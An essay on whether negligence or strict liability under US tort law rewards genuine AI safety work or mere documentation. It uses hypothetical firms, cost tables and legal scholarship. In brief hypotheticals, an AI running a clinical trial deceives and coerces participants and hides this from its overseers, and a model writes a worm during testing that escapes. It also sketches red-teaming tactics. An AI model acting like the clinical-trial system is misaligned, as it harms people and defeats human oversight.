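# Would strict liability or negligence reward real AI alignment work, or only its documentation?

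## Liability rules, safety work and its documentation

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a civil wrong sue for money. In the United States, it is mostly state law that judges have made case by case, and it applies to AI developers by default, even without a statute about AI. When an AI system injures someone, a court can apply one of two kinds of rule to the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its system caused, however careful it was. Legal scholars disagree about which rule suits AI, partly because they disagree about incentives. A company that fears lawsuits can spend money making its models safer or producing records that make it look careful.

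Two hypothetical companies, Mender and Filer, sell similar chatbots and have the same safety budget. Mender pays people to find conversations in which its model goes along with a suicidal user's plans, then retrains the model until it mostly stops. Its engineers keep few notes. Filer writes a safety policy, holds review meetings with signed minutes, and publishes a long report on tests that its model was certain to pass. A year later, Mender's model has injured two users and Filer's has injured ten.

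Under strict liability, Mender pays for two injuries and Filer for ten, and the court doesn't need evidence of either company's safety work. Mender's retraining still benefits it by preventing eight injuries it would otherwise have had to pay for. Negligence is harder to predict. If the court can see what each company actually did, it may excuse Mender for both injuries and make Filer pay for all ten, which widens the gap between them. If the court has little evidence beyond the companies' files, it may excuse Filer and make Mender pay, even though Mender's model caused a fifth as many injuries as Filer's.

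### What an injured person has to prove

A person who sues for negligence, the plaintiff, must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, condenses these into three questions and omits duty, because the judge decides whether a duty exists. The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

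When a model's own behaviour leads to physical injury, duty is seldom an obstacle to a negligence claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and concludes that the customer would recover nothing under existing negligence law. Negligence law therefore does little to reward a developer for working hard to prevent such fraud, since the developer is unlikely to be sued over it.

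Breach means failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff usually proves it by pointing to an untaken precaution, a specific step that the defendant should have taken and didn't. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the law professor Gabriel Weil predicted in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company which did all the standard testing and training would probably escape liability for a scam run on its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to work. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence, because a court can also find that releasing a product was itself unreasonable given the danger that remained. They agree that the plaintiff has to persuade a court that the developer failed to take reasonable care in some way.

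In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Showing that the developer was careless and that its model caused the injury is not enough. If the complaint is that the developer skipped a test, the plaintiff must show that running the test would have prevented the harm, for example because the developer would then have held the model back or added a safeguard. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often ease this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

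Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, but still has to prove harm and causation. The claim also has to fall under one of two main legal doctrines.

One route to strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. Under the model instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, the blaster is liable "regardless of the amount of care used". Courts often look for the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School. Under that definition, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under an older version, reprinted in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007), judges weigh how common the activity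 is alongside other factors, including whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk.

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and typically decline to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. The activity must also be uncommon, which Ramakrishnan says becomes harder to argue as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. Shavell (2018) regards this requirement as a serious policy mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that enough people take up. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI is too varied for one strict rule because a treadmill with AI in it is nothing like an AI demolition machine. Safety work could also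 weaken the case for strict liability, since a developer that can show that reasonable care makes its models safe has a good argument that its activity is not abnormally dangerous and so belongs under negligence.

The other route is product liability, which covers harm from defective products. It protects people other than the buyer, which Lawfare traces to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case that let injured people sue a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled, although a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot does. Product liability is strict in name, but several of the tests for a design defect come close to testing whether the maker was careful. Liability also depends on what counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability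 for the Age of AI*, argues that harm alone should not prove a malfunction if consumers were adequately warned of the remaining danger. On that reading, even "strict" liability would leave some injured people without compensation from the maker.

Product liability also covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to things that someone has sold or distributed. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. Because nobody has sold anything at that point, the owners of the machines would have to rely on negligence or persuade a court that the testing was abnormally dangerous.

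A case follows the same procedure under either rule. The plaintiff generally carries the burden of proof, which in a civil case means showing that a claim is "more likely to be true than not true", in the wording that the law firm California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer reproduces in *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200* (2023). Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions in a stage called discovery, which may be when an outsider first reads a developer's internal test results. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so safety work often benefits a developer by lowering the settlement, which lawyers negotiate by guessing what a jury would think of that work.

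A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages to make up for the loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish conscious disregard of a risk. In California, the misconduct behind a punitive award must be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensatory damages. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025) explains this standard to jurors as a high probability that the fact is true.

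### Safety work and the papers it yields

A modern AI model is a vast array of numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, its developer has to find out afterwards what it will do.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might write five hundred conversations in which a simulated user hints at self-harm, run the model on them, and score its replies against a fixed standard. This gives a rate they can compare with the rate for last year's model. Other evaluations measure abilities, such as the OpenAI tests for biological risk that Ramakrishnan cites. After those tests, the company reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point.

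In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully, changing tactics as they go. If a request fails, a tester may pose as a nurse or split the request into harmless-looking pieces. This finds failures that the designer of a fixed test never thought of, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter them.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model gives a deceptive answer, then check whether suppressing the pattern changes the answer. Knowing why a model behaved well in a test would give some idea of whether the good behaviour will last, which the test score alone does not show.

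Alignment training changes the model itself, so that it does what its developer intends and avoids what the developer has ruled out. In the simplest version, people write examples of good replies and the model learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses people's judgements of replies to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores the main model's output. The developer then adjusts the main model towards higher scores. Evaluation, red-teaming and most interpretability research produce knowledge, which makes users safer only if someone acts on it, say by retraining the model, adding a filter or delaying the release.

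All of this work produces documents. A system card is a report published with a model that describes the developer's tests and their results. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. California and New York now require frontier developers to have one. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is the most demanding of the three because it has to reach a conclusion, and critics can challenge each step of the argument.

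OpenAI has already used such a document in litigation, citing its public safety scorecard as evidence that it had tested its model thoroughly in its answer to a lawsuit over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine.

### Where real work ends and paper begins

Real safety work lowers the probability or size of harm, or finds out how likely or large the harm is. Paper compliance consists of records and procedures that show care to an outsider without lowering risk. Both definitions depend on effects rather than motive or format, so a conscientious employee can produce paper compliance in good faith, and a spreadsheet can be part of real safety work.

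A rough way to check whether a document contributes to safety is to imagine losing it on the day it is finished. If Filer lost its signed minutes, no user would be worse off. But if Mender's engineers work from a list of every prompt that still breaks their model, with the name of the engineer responsible for each, then without it they would miss some of the failures, and the next model might well ship with the same flaws.

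Mender's thin notes also make it harder to rebut a claim of carelessness. The plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove breach, so Mender doesn't have to prove that it was careful. But once the plaintiff's expert has testified that a careful company would have tested for this failure, Mender needs an answer, and an engineer's memory of running the test two years earlier is weak evidence. Records would matter even more if courts adopted a proposal by Ramakrishnan to let juries infer carelessness from a model's egregious behaviour alone, because Mender would then need to explain itself from the start.

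Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) treat documentation as part of safety in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that secrecy about testing and governance makes developers' claims hard to verify and liability hard to assign after an accident, and they propose a documentation system that borrows from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. This is good advice for Mender, although its notes could also help a plaintiff show that it knew of a danger. The advice does less to distinguish Mender from Filer, which already documents everything. More documentation helps a court tell them apart only if someone can check it against the model.

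Some work is hard to classify as safety work or documentation even when all the facts are known. Suppose a developer has announced a launch date, and a capable team runs a well-designed evaluation of how the model responds to users in crisis. The results arrive the evening before the launch. Nobody has decided what score would be too low, and nobody who reads the results has the authority to delay, so the launch would go ahead whatever the score.

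The evaluation is real safety work by the definition above, because it measured how large a risk was. It did not help the people who used the model the next morning, but it may help later users if the team uses the results to build a monitor or train the next model. If the company cites the evaluation in its system card as a reason the release was safe, that use is paper compliance, however good the science was.

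The causation rule makes this kind of test attractive to a company that cares mainly about lawsuits. If the developer had skipped the evaluation, an injured user would have struggled to win by pointing to the omission, because running it would not have prevented the injury. But a developer that ran it can show the jury a competent, dated test, and the plaintiff has to find out, probably through discovery, that no result could have stopped the launch.

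## What each rule pays for real work and for paperwork

Economists compare liability rules by asking how much a company that cared only about money would spend on safety under each. Later economists have built on the comparison in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). His company chooses the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay, which are the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. Each extra dollar of care lowers the expected harm by less than the one before. Society would want the company to stop at the point where a further dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

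Under strict liability the company stops there, because it pays for all the harm and so faces the same costs as society. Negligence produces the same level of care if the court sets due care at exactly that point and never misjudges what a company did. A company that falls short pays for all the harm, as it would under strict liability, so it has good reason to meet the standard. Once it does, it owes nothing and would gain nothing from spending more on care. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining harm, and therefore in how much of a risky activity companies take on.

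Shavell also explains why customers can't always do this job without the courts. Suppose diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but not which restaurants are dirty. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to spend enough. People choosing between Mender's chatbot and Filer's are in much the same position.

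In a footnote, Shavell assumes that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care, and leaves readers to adjust the argument if they can't. The adjustment matters a great deal for AI developers, because paperwork that changes nothing about the model can benefit them only if a court might misjudge whether they took due care.

### Adding paperwork to the comparison

Call the probability of harm p, the size of the harm L, and the chance that a court finds due care q. Real work lowers p, and raises q as well if the court can see it. Paperwork raises q and leaves p where it was. The developer's expected cost is then:

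- under strict liability, pL plus spending
- under negligence, p(1 − q)L plus spending

Suppose a developer's model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 million. Real work costs $20 million and cuts the chance to 2%. It is worth doing because it prevents $30 million of expected harm. Paperwork costs $2 million.

Under negligence, the developer's chance of being cleared depends on the court. In an accurate court, the chance is 90% if it did the real work and 10% if it didn't, regardless of its paperwork. In a credulous court, the chance is 90% with both real work and paperwork, 80% with paperwork alone, and 10% with neither.

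| Total expected cost, $ million | Strict liability | Negligence, accurate court | Negligence, credulous court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Paperwork only | 52 | 47 | 12 |
| Real work only | 40 | 22 | 20 to 40 |
| Both | 42 | 24 | 24 |

The range in the last column depends on how often the credulous court clears real work that nobody wrote up.

Under strict liability, the developer gains $10 million by doing the real work, which is exactly what society gains from it. Under negligence with the accurate court, the developer gains $23 million. This gain is larger because the developer's liability falls both because the work prevents harm and because the developer was careful.

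Filer's choice is the cheapest before the credulous court. By spending $2 million on paperwork, Filer cuts its total cost from $45 million to $12 million, but the expected harm stays at $50 million, and the victims bear $40 million of it. Mender's total is higher even if the court treats it perfectly, because its real work alone costs $20 million.

Paperwork alone becomes the cheapest option once it clears the developer more than 56% of the time. Even if the court always cleared documented real work, that threshold would rise only to 60%. The cost of the real work matters more. The threshold is 76% if the work costs $10 million, but 40% if it costs $28 million, when it is still barely worth doing. So a court that is easily fooled by paperwork most threatens expensive safety work, even when society would gain from that work.

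Ramakrishnan says the choice of rule could shift influence inside a company. For harms large enough to bankrupt a developer, he notes that under negligence a general counsel can tell the leadership that following or exceeding best practice will give some legal protection. Under strict liability the counsel loses that argument, and he expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks. He counts this as a point for negligence. That is right if the lawyers ask for whatever would convince an accurate court, but a lawyer who expects a credulous court could make the same argument and ask for Filer's minutes.

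The example also assumes that a convincing file costs the same whether or not there is any work behind it. *Precaution with endogenous litigation choices* (MacKenzie, 2014) assumes instead that, under negligence, taking precaution makes a company's evidence cheaper to produce, because the company can present what it really did. Under strict liability, precaution brings no such discount. In the model, a company first chooses how much precaution to take. If an accident follows, the company and the victim each decide how much to spend on the trial, and whoever puts in more effort is more likely to win, subject to any legal presumption that favours one side. MacKenzie finds that negligence leads to more precaution than strict liability when the discount is large enough.

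With the figures above, paperwork without safety work would lose its advantage if a file good enough to win 80% of the time cost $14 million or more to fake. A safety policy or a set of signed minutes is unlikely to cost that much to fake, and each costs about the same to produce with or without any safety work. It would be much harder to fake a dated list of failing prompts and successive versions of the model that fail on fewer of them.

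### When nobody knows where the standard lies

A court's mistakes change how much care a company takes even if paperwork plays no part. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, study a company that must act before it knows what standard the court will apply. In one example, a railroad's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railroad knows only that the more risk it takes, the more likely a court is to find it liable.

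This uncertainty pushes in two directions. The company may escape liability, so it saves only part of the harm that its precautions prevent, and that tempts it to take too little care. But more care also improves its chance of being cleared, and so of not paying for the harm that still happens, which tempts it to take too much. In symbols, let x be the amount of risk, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that the court finds the company liable. At the socially best level x*, the company gains by running a little more risk if

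[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

is positive, and by running a little less if it is negative. L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk.

The accurate court in the example creates both pressures. Real work saves the developer $43 million by cutting its expected liability from $45 million to $2 million. Under strict liability, the same work would save it $30 million, the value of the harm prevented. Under the accurate court, preventing that harm saves only $27 million, because the court would have held a careless developer liable only 90% of the time. The other $16 million is saved on the $20 million of harm that remains, because the work cuts the developer's chance of having to pay for it from 90% to 10%. A developer facing this court would therefore spend up to $43 million on work that prevents only $30 million of harm.

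Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much care or too little even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Too little care is most likely when the best precautions remove almost all of the risk, because little harm is then left and being cleared of liability for it saves the company little. If the real work in the example removed the risk entirely, it would prevent $50 million of harm but save the developer only $45 million. According to Schwartz's *Legal Error* (1998), companies generally take too much care unless judges and juries differ greatly in how much they demand.

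Calfee and Craswell's company can improve its chances in court only by reducing risk, but Filer can do so more cheaply by building a file. The credulous court clears Filer 80% of the time on the file alone, so real work can add only another ten percentage points. That work would cost $20 million and save Filer $8 million in liability: $6 million for the harm prevented, which it would have paid for only one time in five, and $2 million for the better chance of being cleared.

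A court's errors can remove the incentive to do real work even if the court gives paperwork no weight. With a court that decided by tossing a coin, the developer would expect to pay $25 million if it did nothing and $30 million if it did the real work. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which people choose whether to obey a rule. In those models, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty both weaken the reason to obey, because each reduces the difference in expected punishment between obeying and disobeying.

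When wrongdoers often escape liability, the traditional remedy is to raise the damages. If a careless company pays only one time in five, it would be charged five times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this overshoots when a court makes a careless company pay for all the harm, including harm that due care would not have prevented, because higher damages also make being cleared more valuable. In the example, damages of two and a half times the harm are enough to make paperwork alone and paperwork plus real work come out equal, at $27 million each. Punitive damages could supply the extra, but they require conscious disregard, which a developer with a persuasive file is well placed to deny.

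The accurate court may be accurate only about the precautions it considers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects judges to look little further than well-established safety practices. Suppose a developer has done the real work and could cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1% with a new method costing $4 million. Under strict liability, the method would save the developer $10 million in expected damages. A negligence court that had never heard of the method would clear the developer 90% of the time with or without it, so the saving would be only $1 million. Shavell (1980) made the general point that companies tend to underinvest in anything courts leave out of the standard of care, and his example was research into safety technology.

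Baumann and Friehe (2021), in *Strict Liability and Negligence with Search for Precautionary Measures*, study companies that know a basic precaution and must pay to find out whether a better one exists. Strict liability can do better when a better precaution is moderately likely to exist and searching for it is expensive, which they think is typical of new and complex activities. Negligence does better when a better precaution almost certainly exists or almost certainly doesn't, or when searching is cheap. Much of alignment work seems new and complex, but someone who thought better methods almost certain to exist could use the same result to argue for negligence.

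### Harm that due care would not have prevented

The accurate court's advantage over strict liability depends on the assumption that a developer found careless pays for the whole $1 billion, even if the real work would not have prevented the disaster. In the example, that work would only have cut the risk from 5% to 2%, so two in five disasters would have happened anyway.

Schwartz describes a reply to Calfee and Craswell by the legal scholars Kahan and Grady that relies on this point. In Kahan's example, a cricket club needs a fence around its ground, and a court wrongly demands eleven feet when ten is the sensible height. If the club builds a ten-foot fence and a ball flies over at twenty feet and hits someone, the club owes nothing, because an eleven-foot fence wouldn't have stopped the ball either. The club is liable only for balls that cross between ten and eleven feet, and paying for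 those injuries is cheaper than raising the fence. It therefore builds the ten-foot fence, and the court's mistake does not cause it to take excessive care.

If courts applied this reasoning to the developer, doing nothing would expose it to $30 million of expected harm rather than $50 million. If a developer that did the real work also owed nothing, the accurate court would reward real work with a saving of $27 million, slightly less than the $30 million under strict liability. Paperwork would become more tempting because the developer would face less liability if its paperwork failed. Paperwork alone would be the cheapest option before the credulous court if it succeeded more than 40% of the time, down from 56%.

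Courts can do this sorting for cricket balls, but Schwartz doubts that they can when precautions only change the odds of harm. A speeding driver, for example, might have hit the same pedestrian at a lawful speed. Schwartz notes that courts often ignore the question and hold the careless person liable for all the harm. A court that applied the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", literally would award all or nothing. If a developer skipped real work that prevents three disasters in five, that work would more likely than not have prevented the one that occurred, so the victims would recover in full. If the work prevented only two in five, the developer would owe nothing, however little the work would have cost.

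### Spending money to avoid being traced

Strict liability makes paperwork about care worthless, but it gives the developer a strong incentive to keep victims from proving that its model hurt them. Suppose the developer can spend $5 million to make half of the harm untraceable to its model. Under strict liability, concealment alone costs it $30 million in total, compared with $40 million for real work alone and $35 million for both, so it hides the harm and skips the safety work. Under the accurate negligence court, concealment alone costs $27.5 million and real work alone costs $22 million, so the developer does the real work and has no reason to hide the harm.

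Economists who build concealment of this kind into their models tend to favour negligence. Deffains and Rouillon (2018), in *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance*, let a company influence both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court then finds it liable, and conclude that only negligence is efficient. *Precaution v. avoidance* reaches the same conclusion for companies that can invest in both care and avoidance. These results depend on what the spending on avoidance achieves. Spending that makes it less likely that anyone will connect the company with the accident badly weakens strict liability. Spending that gives the company a reputation for carefulness it hasn't earned weakens negligence but doesn't affect strict liability.

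Ramakrishnan applies the tracing problem to AI. A developer can keep its model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run it privately. If a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show which model it was. A developer therefore has less to fear from lawsuits if it releases a model in a way that makes the model harder to identify, even if that way is more dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that this tempts developers under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence they also have to worry that a court will find the riskier release careless.

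### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has good figures for them. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts err or how those errors affect behaviour, and that the theory of legal error had not yet produced useful predictions or a basis for specific reforms. Research on medical malpractice and juries gives some idea of how accurate courts are, but none of it measures how often a jury would believe an AI developer's system card.

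The arithmetic also assumes that the developer can pay the full $1 billion, which fails for the largest harms, and that it treats a 5% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million. Most companies would pay more than $50 million to avoid that risk. Calfee and Craswell show that this risk aversion strengthens the incentive to take excessive care, because it makes a higher chance of being cleared more valuable. By the same logic, it would make a risk-averse board more willing to spend money on paperwork.

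Finally, the example assumes that every victim sues. Someone who has lost $100,000 and would have to spend $30,000 on a lawsuit will probably sue a developer with nothing on file, because a 90% chance of winning is worth $90,000. If the developer has a file that the credulous court would accept four times out of five, the claim is worth only $20,000 and the victim won't sue. The developer then never pays, rather than paying one time in five as in the table. Under strict liability the file wouldn't change the victim's chances, though many people with smaller losses would still find a lawsuit too expensive.

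## Harms too large to pay for, release decisions and long-term research

A developer can't pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. According to Shavell (2005), such a company takes too little care and does the risky activity too often, because it expects to pay for only some of the harm. The harm from a large AI accident could easily exceed a developer's assets. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a deadlier virus.

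Ramakrishnan argues that this ceiling on payment is a reason to prefer a negligence rule. In a footnote, he imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% with no safety regime, 1% with a basic regime costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive one costing $200 million. He leaves the sums to the reader. Under strict liability, they come out as follows.

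| Safety regime | Remaining risk | Total cost if the developer can pay $200 billion, $ million | Total cost if it can pay only $5 billion, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

A developer that could pay for all the harm it caused would choose the comprehensive regime, which is also best for society. A developer with only $5 billion would choose the basic regime. Moving up to the advanced regime would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm, but it would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $25 million in damages.

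Suppose an accurate negligence court requires the advanced regime. The developer can comply for $50 million and owe nothing, or stay with the basic regime at a total cost of $60 million, so it complies. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million and the basic regime still costs $60 million, so the developer ignores the standard and does less safety work than it would have done under a more lenient one.

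Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. With no safety work, the developer expects to lose $100 million, so liability limited to its assets can't make it worth spending more than that on safety. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, so the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though it would prevent $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced regime for an extra $150 million.

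A richer developer would behave better under either rule. Under strict liability, it would choose the advanced regime once its assets passed $8 billion and the comprehensive one once they passed $37.5 billion. Under negligence, the thresholds would be $4 billion and $30 billion if the court were accurate and required the regime in question.

The advantage of negligence is also easily lost. If a court erred one time in ten in each direction, developers would still choose the advanced regime, but only narrowly, since it would cost them $52.5 million in total against $55 million for the basic one. If the court cleared developers with the basic regime more than one time in five, the advanced regime would never be cheaper. The advantage would also disappear if a careless developer paid only for the harm that due care would have prevented, because the basic regime would then cost $35 million in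 total.

Paperwork alone is especially attractive to a developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The credulous court in the earlier example clears a developer four times out of five on a $2 million file alone. In that court, the $5 billion developer could do no safety work and have an expected cost of $22 million, compared with $54.5 million for the advanced regime and a file. A developer able to pay the full $200 billion would still be better off doing real work, because its expected cost would be $802 million with the file alone and $222 million with the comprehensive regime and a file. Because the $5 billion developer can pay only a fortieth of the harm, real work saves it only a fortieth as much in damages, but the work costs the same.

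In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer chooses between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable and carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the developer has less than $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would take everything it owns. Under negligence, he says, even a modest improvement in its chances of being cleared of negligence would be a significant incentive. For a developer with $900 billion, an improvement of ten percentage points is worth $900 million. But the riskier release adds $40 billion of expected harm, and the developer would still choose it for an extra $1 billion in profit.

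Insolvency can also distort decisions after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that is awaiting trial for more harm than it can pay for. Another disaster would cost it little, because it will probably lose everything anyway, while a risky venture might earn enough to save it. He thinks a negligence rule could reduce the temptation to take that risk, since the developer would have some chance of winning at trial and the jury might hold its recent behaviour against it.

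The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, such as one that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill would leave negligence claims in place. However, a developer that has to pay anyway gains nothing by meeting the negligence standard, so the bill would move Ramakrishnan's developer from the advanced regime back to the basic one. A $5 billion developer could pay for a catastrophe close to the $1 billion threshold, so strict liability would work as it normally does in that case. The institute also argues that victims can't prove negligence when laboratories keep the evidence about design, training and safety choices to themselves. If that is right, courts can't judge negligence as accurately as these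 calculations assume, and negligence loses much of its advantage.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that nobody could collect full damages after a large enough catastrophe. He wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been much worse.

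In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. To make the developer pay for that risk, each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

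Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause, counting only harms small enough to pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if halving the risk of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the catastrophic risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all the harms counted in CT. A plaintiff whose injury has the same cause as the catastrophe would therefore receive more than one whose injury has little to do with it.

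The award in the clinical trial example charges the developer the right amount only if such an incident was certain to happen. If its probability was one in ten, a $2 billion award would mean an expected payment of only $200 million. The formula corrects for this if the jury sets CT at the $1 million of harm expected beforehand, rather than the $10 million that participants actually suffered. The total punitive award then rises to $20 billion, and the insolvency problem returns. Ramakrishnan's developer under the basic regime also imposes $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. It could pay the corrected award out of its $5 billion only if a warning incident had been at least 40% likely. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if companies expect few such incidents.

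Weil also conceded, in an online reply to a reader, that liability might push companies to eliminate the warning incidents "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". The developer in his example could stop its system from recruiting patients, which would protect them but leave the system just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Weil relies on the EP and EA terms to prevent this, because a measure that reduces only the small harms leaves N, and therefore the expected punitive damages, unchanged. The one exception he notes is a developer that eliminates the small harms entirely. There would then be no plaintiff to receive an award, and the developer would avoid the whole $2 billion without reducing the catastrophic risk.

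Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests using evaluations, some to test whether a model is able to cause a given catastrophe and others to estimate how likely it would be to do so if it could. Good evaluations would then be worth a lot of money in court, which might encourage developers to run them. But the jury would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, when it trained or deployed the model. A file of reassuring test results could therefore lower the award even under strict liability, which otherwise gives developers no reason to produce such a file.

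Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal, which drops the usual requirement of conscious disregard. His example awards 200 times the compensation, and courts are reluctant to award such a large multiple. He thinks state courts have the power to change the law, but he would prefer legislation, which could also require developers to carry insurance.

### Whether negligence covers the decision to release

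Some risk usually remains after a developer has taken every known precaution, and the developer must still decide whether to release the model. Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. A negligence court would ask whether he drove carefully, and few judges would let a jury consider whether the extra miles were worth the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would pay for accidents on those miles, so he would take the longer route only if it was worth more to him than the risk.

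Suppose a developer has done all the real alignment work it knows how to do and its model still has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, and releasing the model would earn $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer doesn't release it. If a negligence court looks only at precautions, the developer releases it and the victims bear any harm.

Weil thinks negligence courts would treat frontier AI this way. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. In such cases, a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

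Ramakrishnan cites two cases to support his view that the release itself can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case, the court described a drug company's duty of care as a continuum, from warning of a danger to keeping the drug off the market. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case, Lord Reid remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

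These passages are a good answer to the claim that negligence can never reach the decision to release, but they are less help in predicting how often it would. The Pennsylvania court described a drug that the company knew, or should have known, was "too harmful to be used by anyone". A chatbot that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster doesn't fit those words, even if the disaster would outweigh all the help. Lord Reid's remark has no such limit, but it concerned one cricket ground, and a club that has to leave a ground can look for another. Ramakrishnan himself cites a comment in the *Restatement (Third)* that gives judges some room to dismiss a claim that merely making a product was careless.

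Weil's premise is also too strong. A developer that can't predict what its model will do can still release it to a few users first, watch how they use it, or wait. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should have taken any of these precautions, but would have to show that it would have prevented the injury. The two men's disagreement matters most when only withholding the model would have prevented the injury.

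For those cases, Ramakrishnan expects little sympathy from jurors. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating how carefully someone acted from the choice to engage in the activity at all. Jurors who tolerate a scenic drive may not tolerate the release of a dangerous AI system. He also reports finding no case in which a developer sued over its model's dangerous behaviour pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

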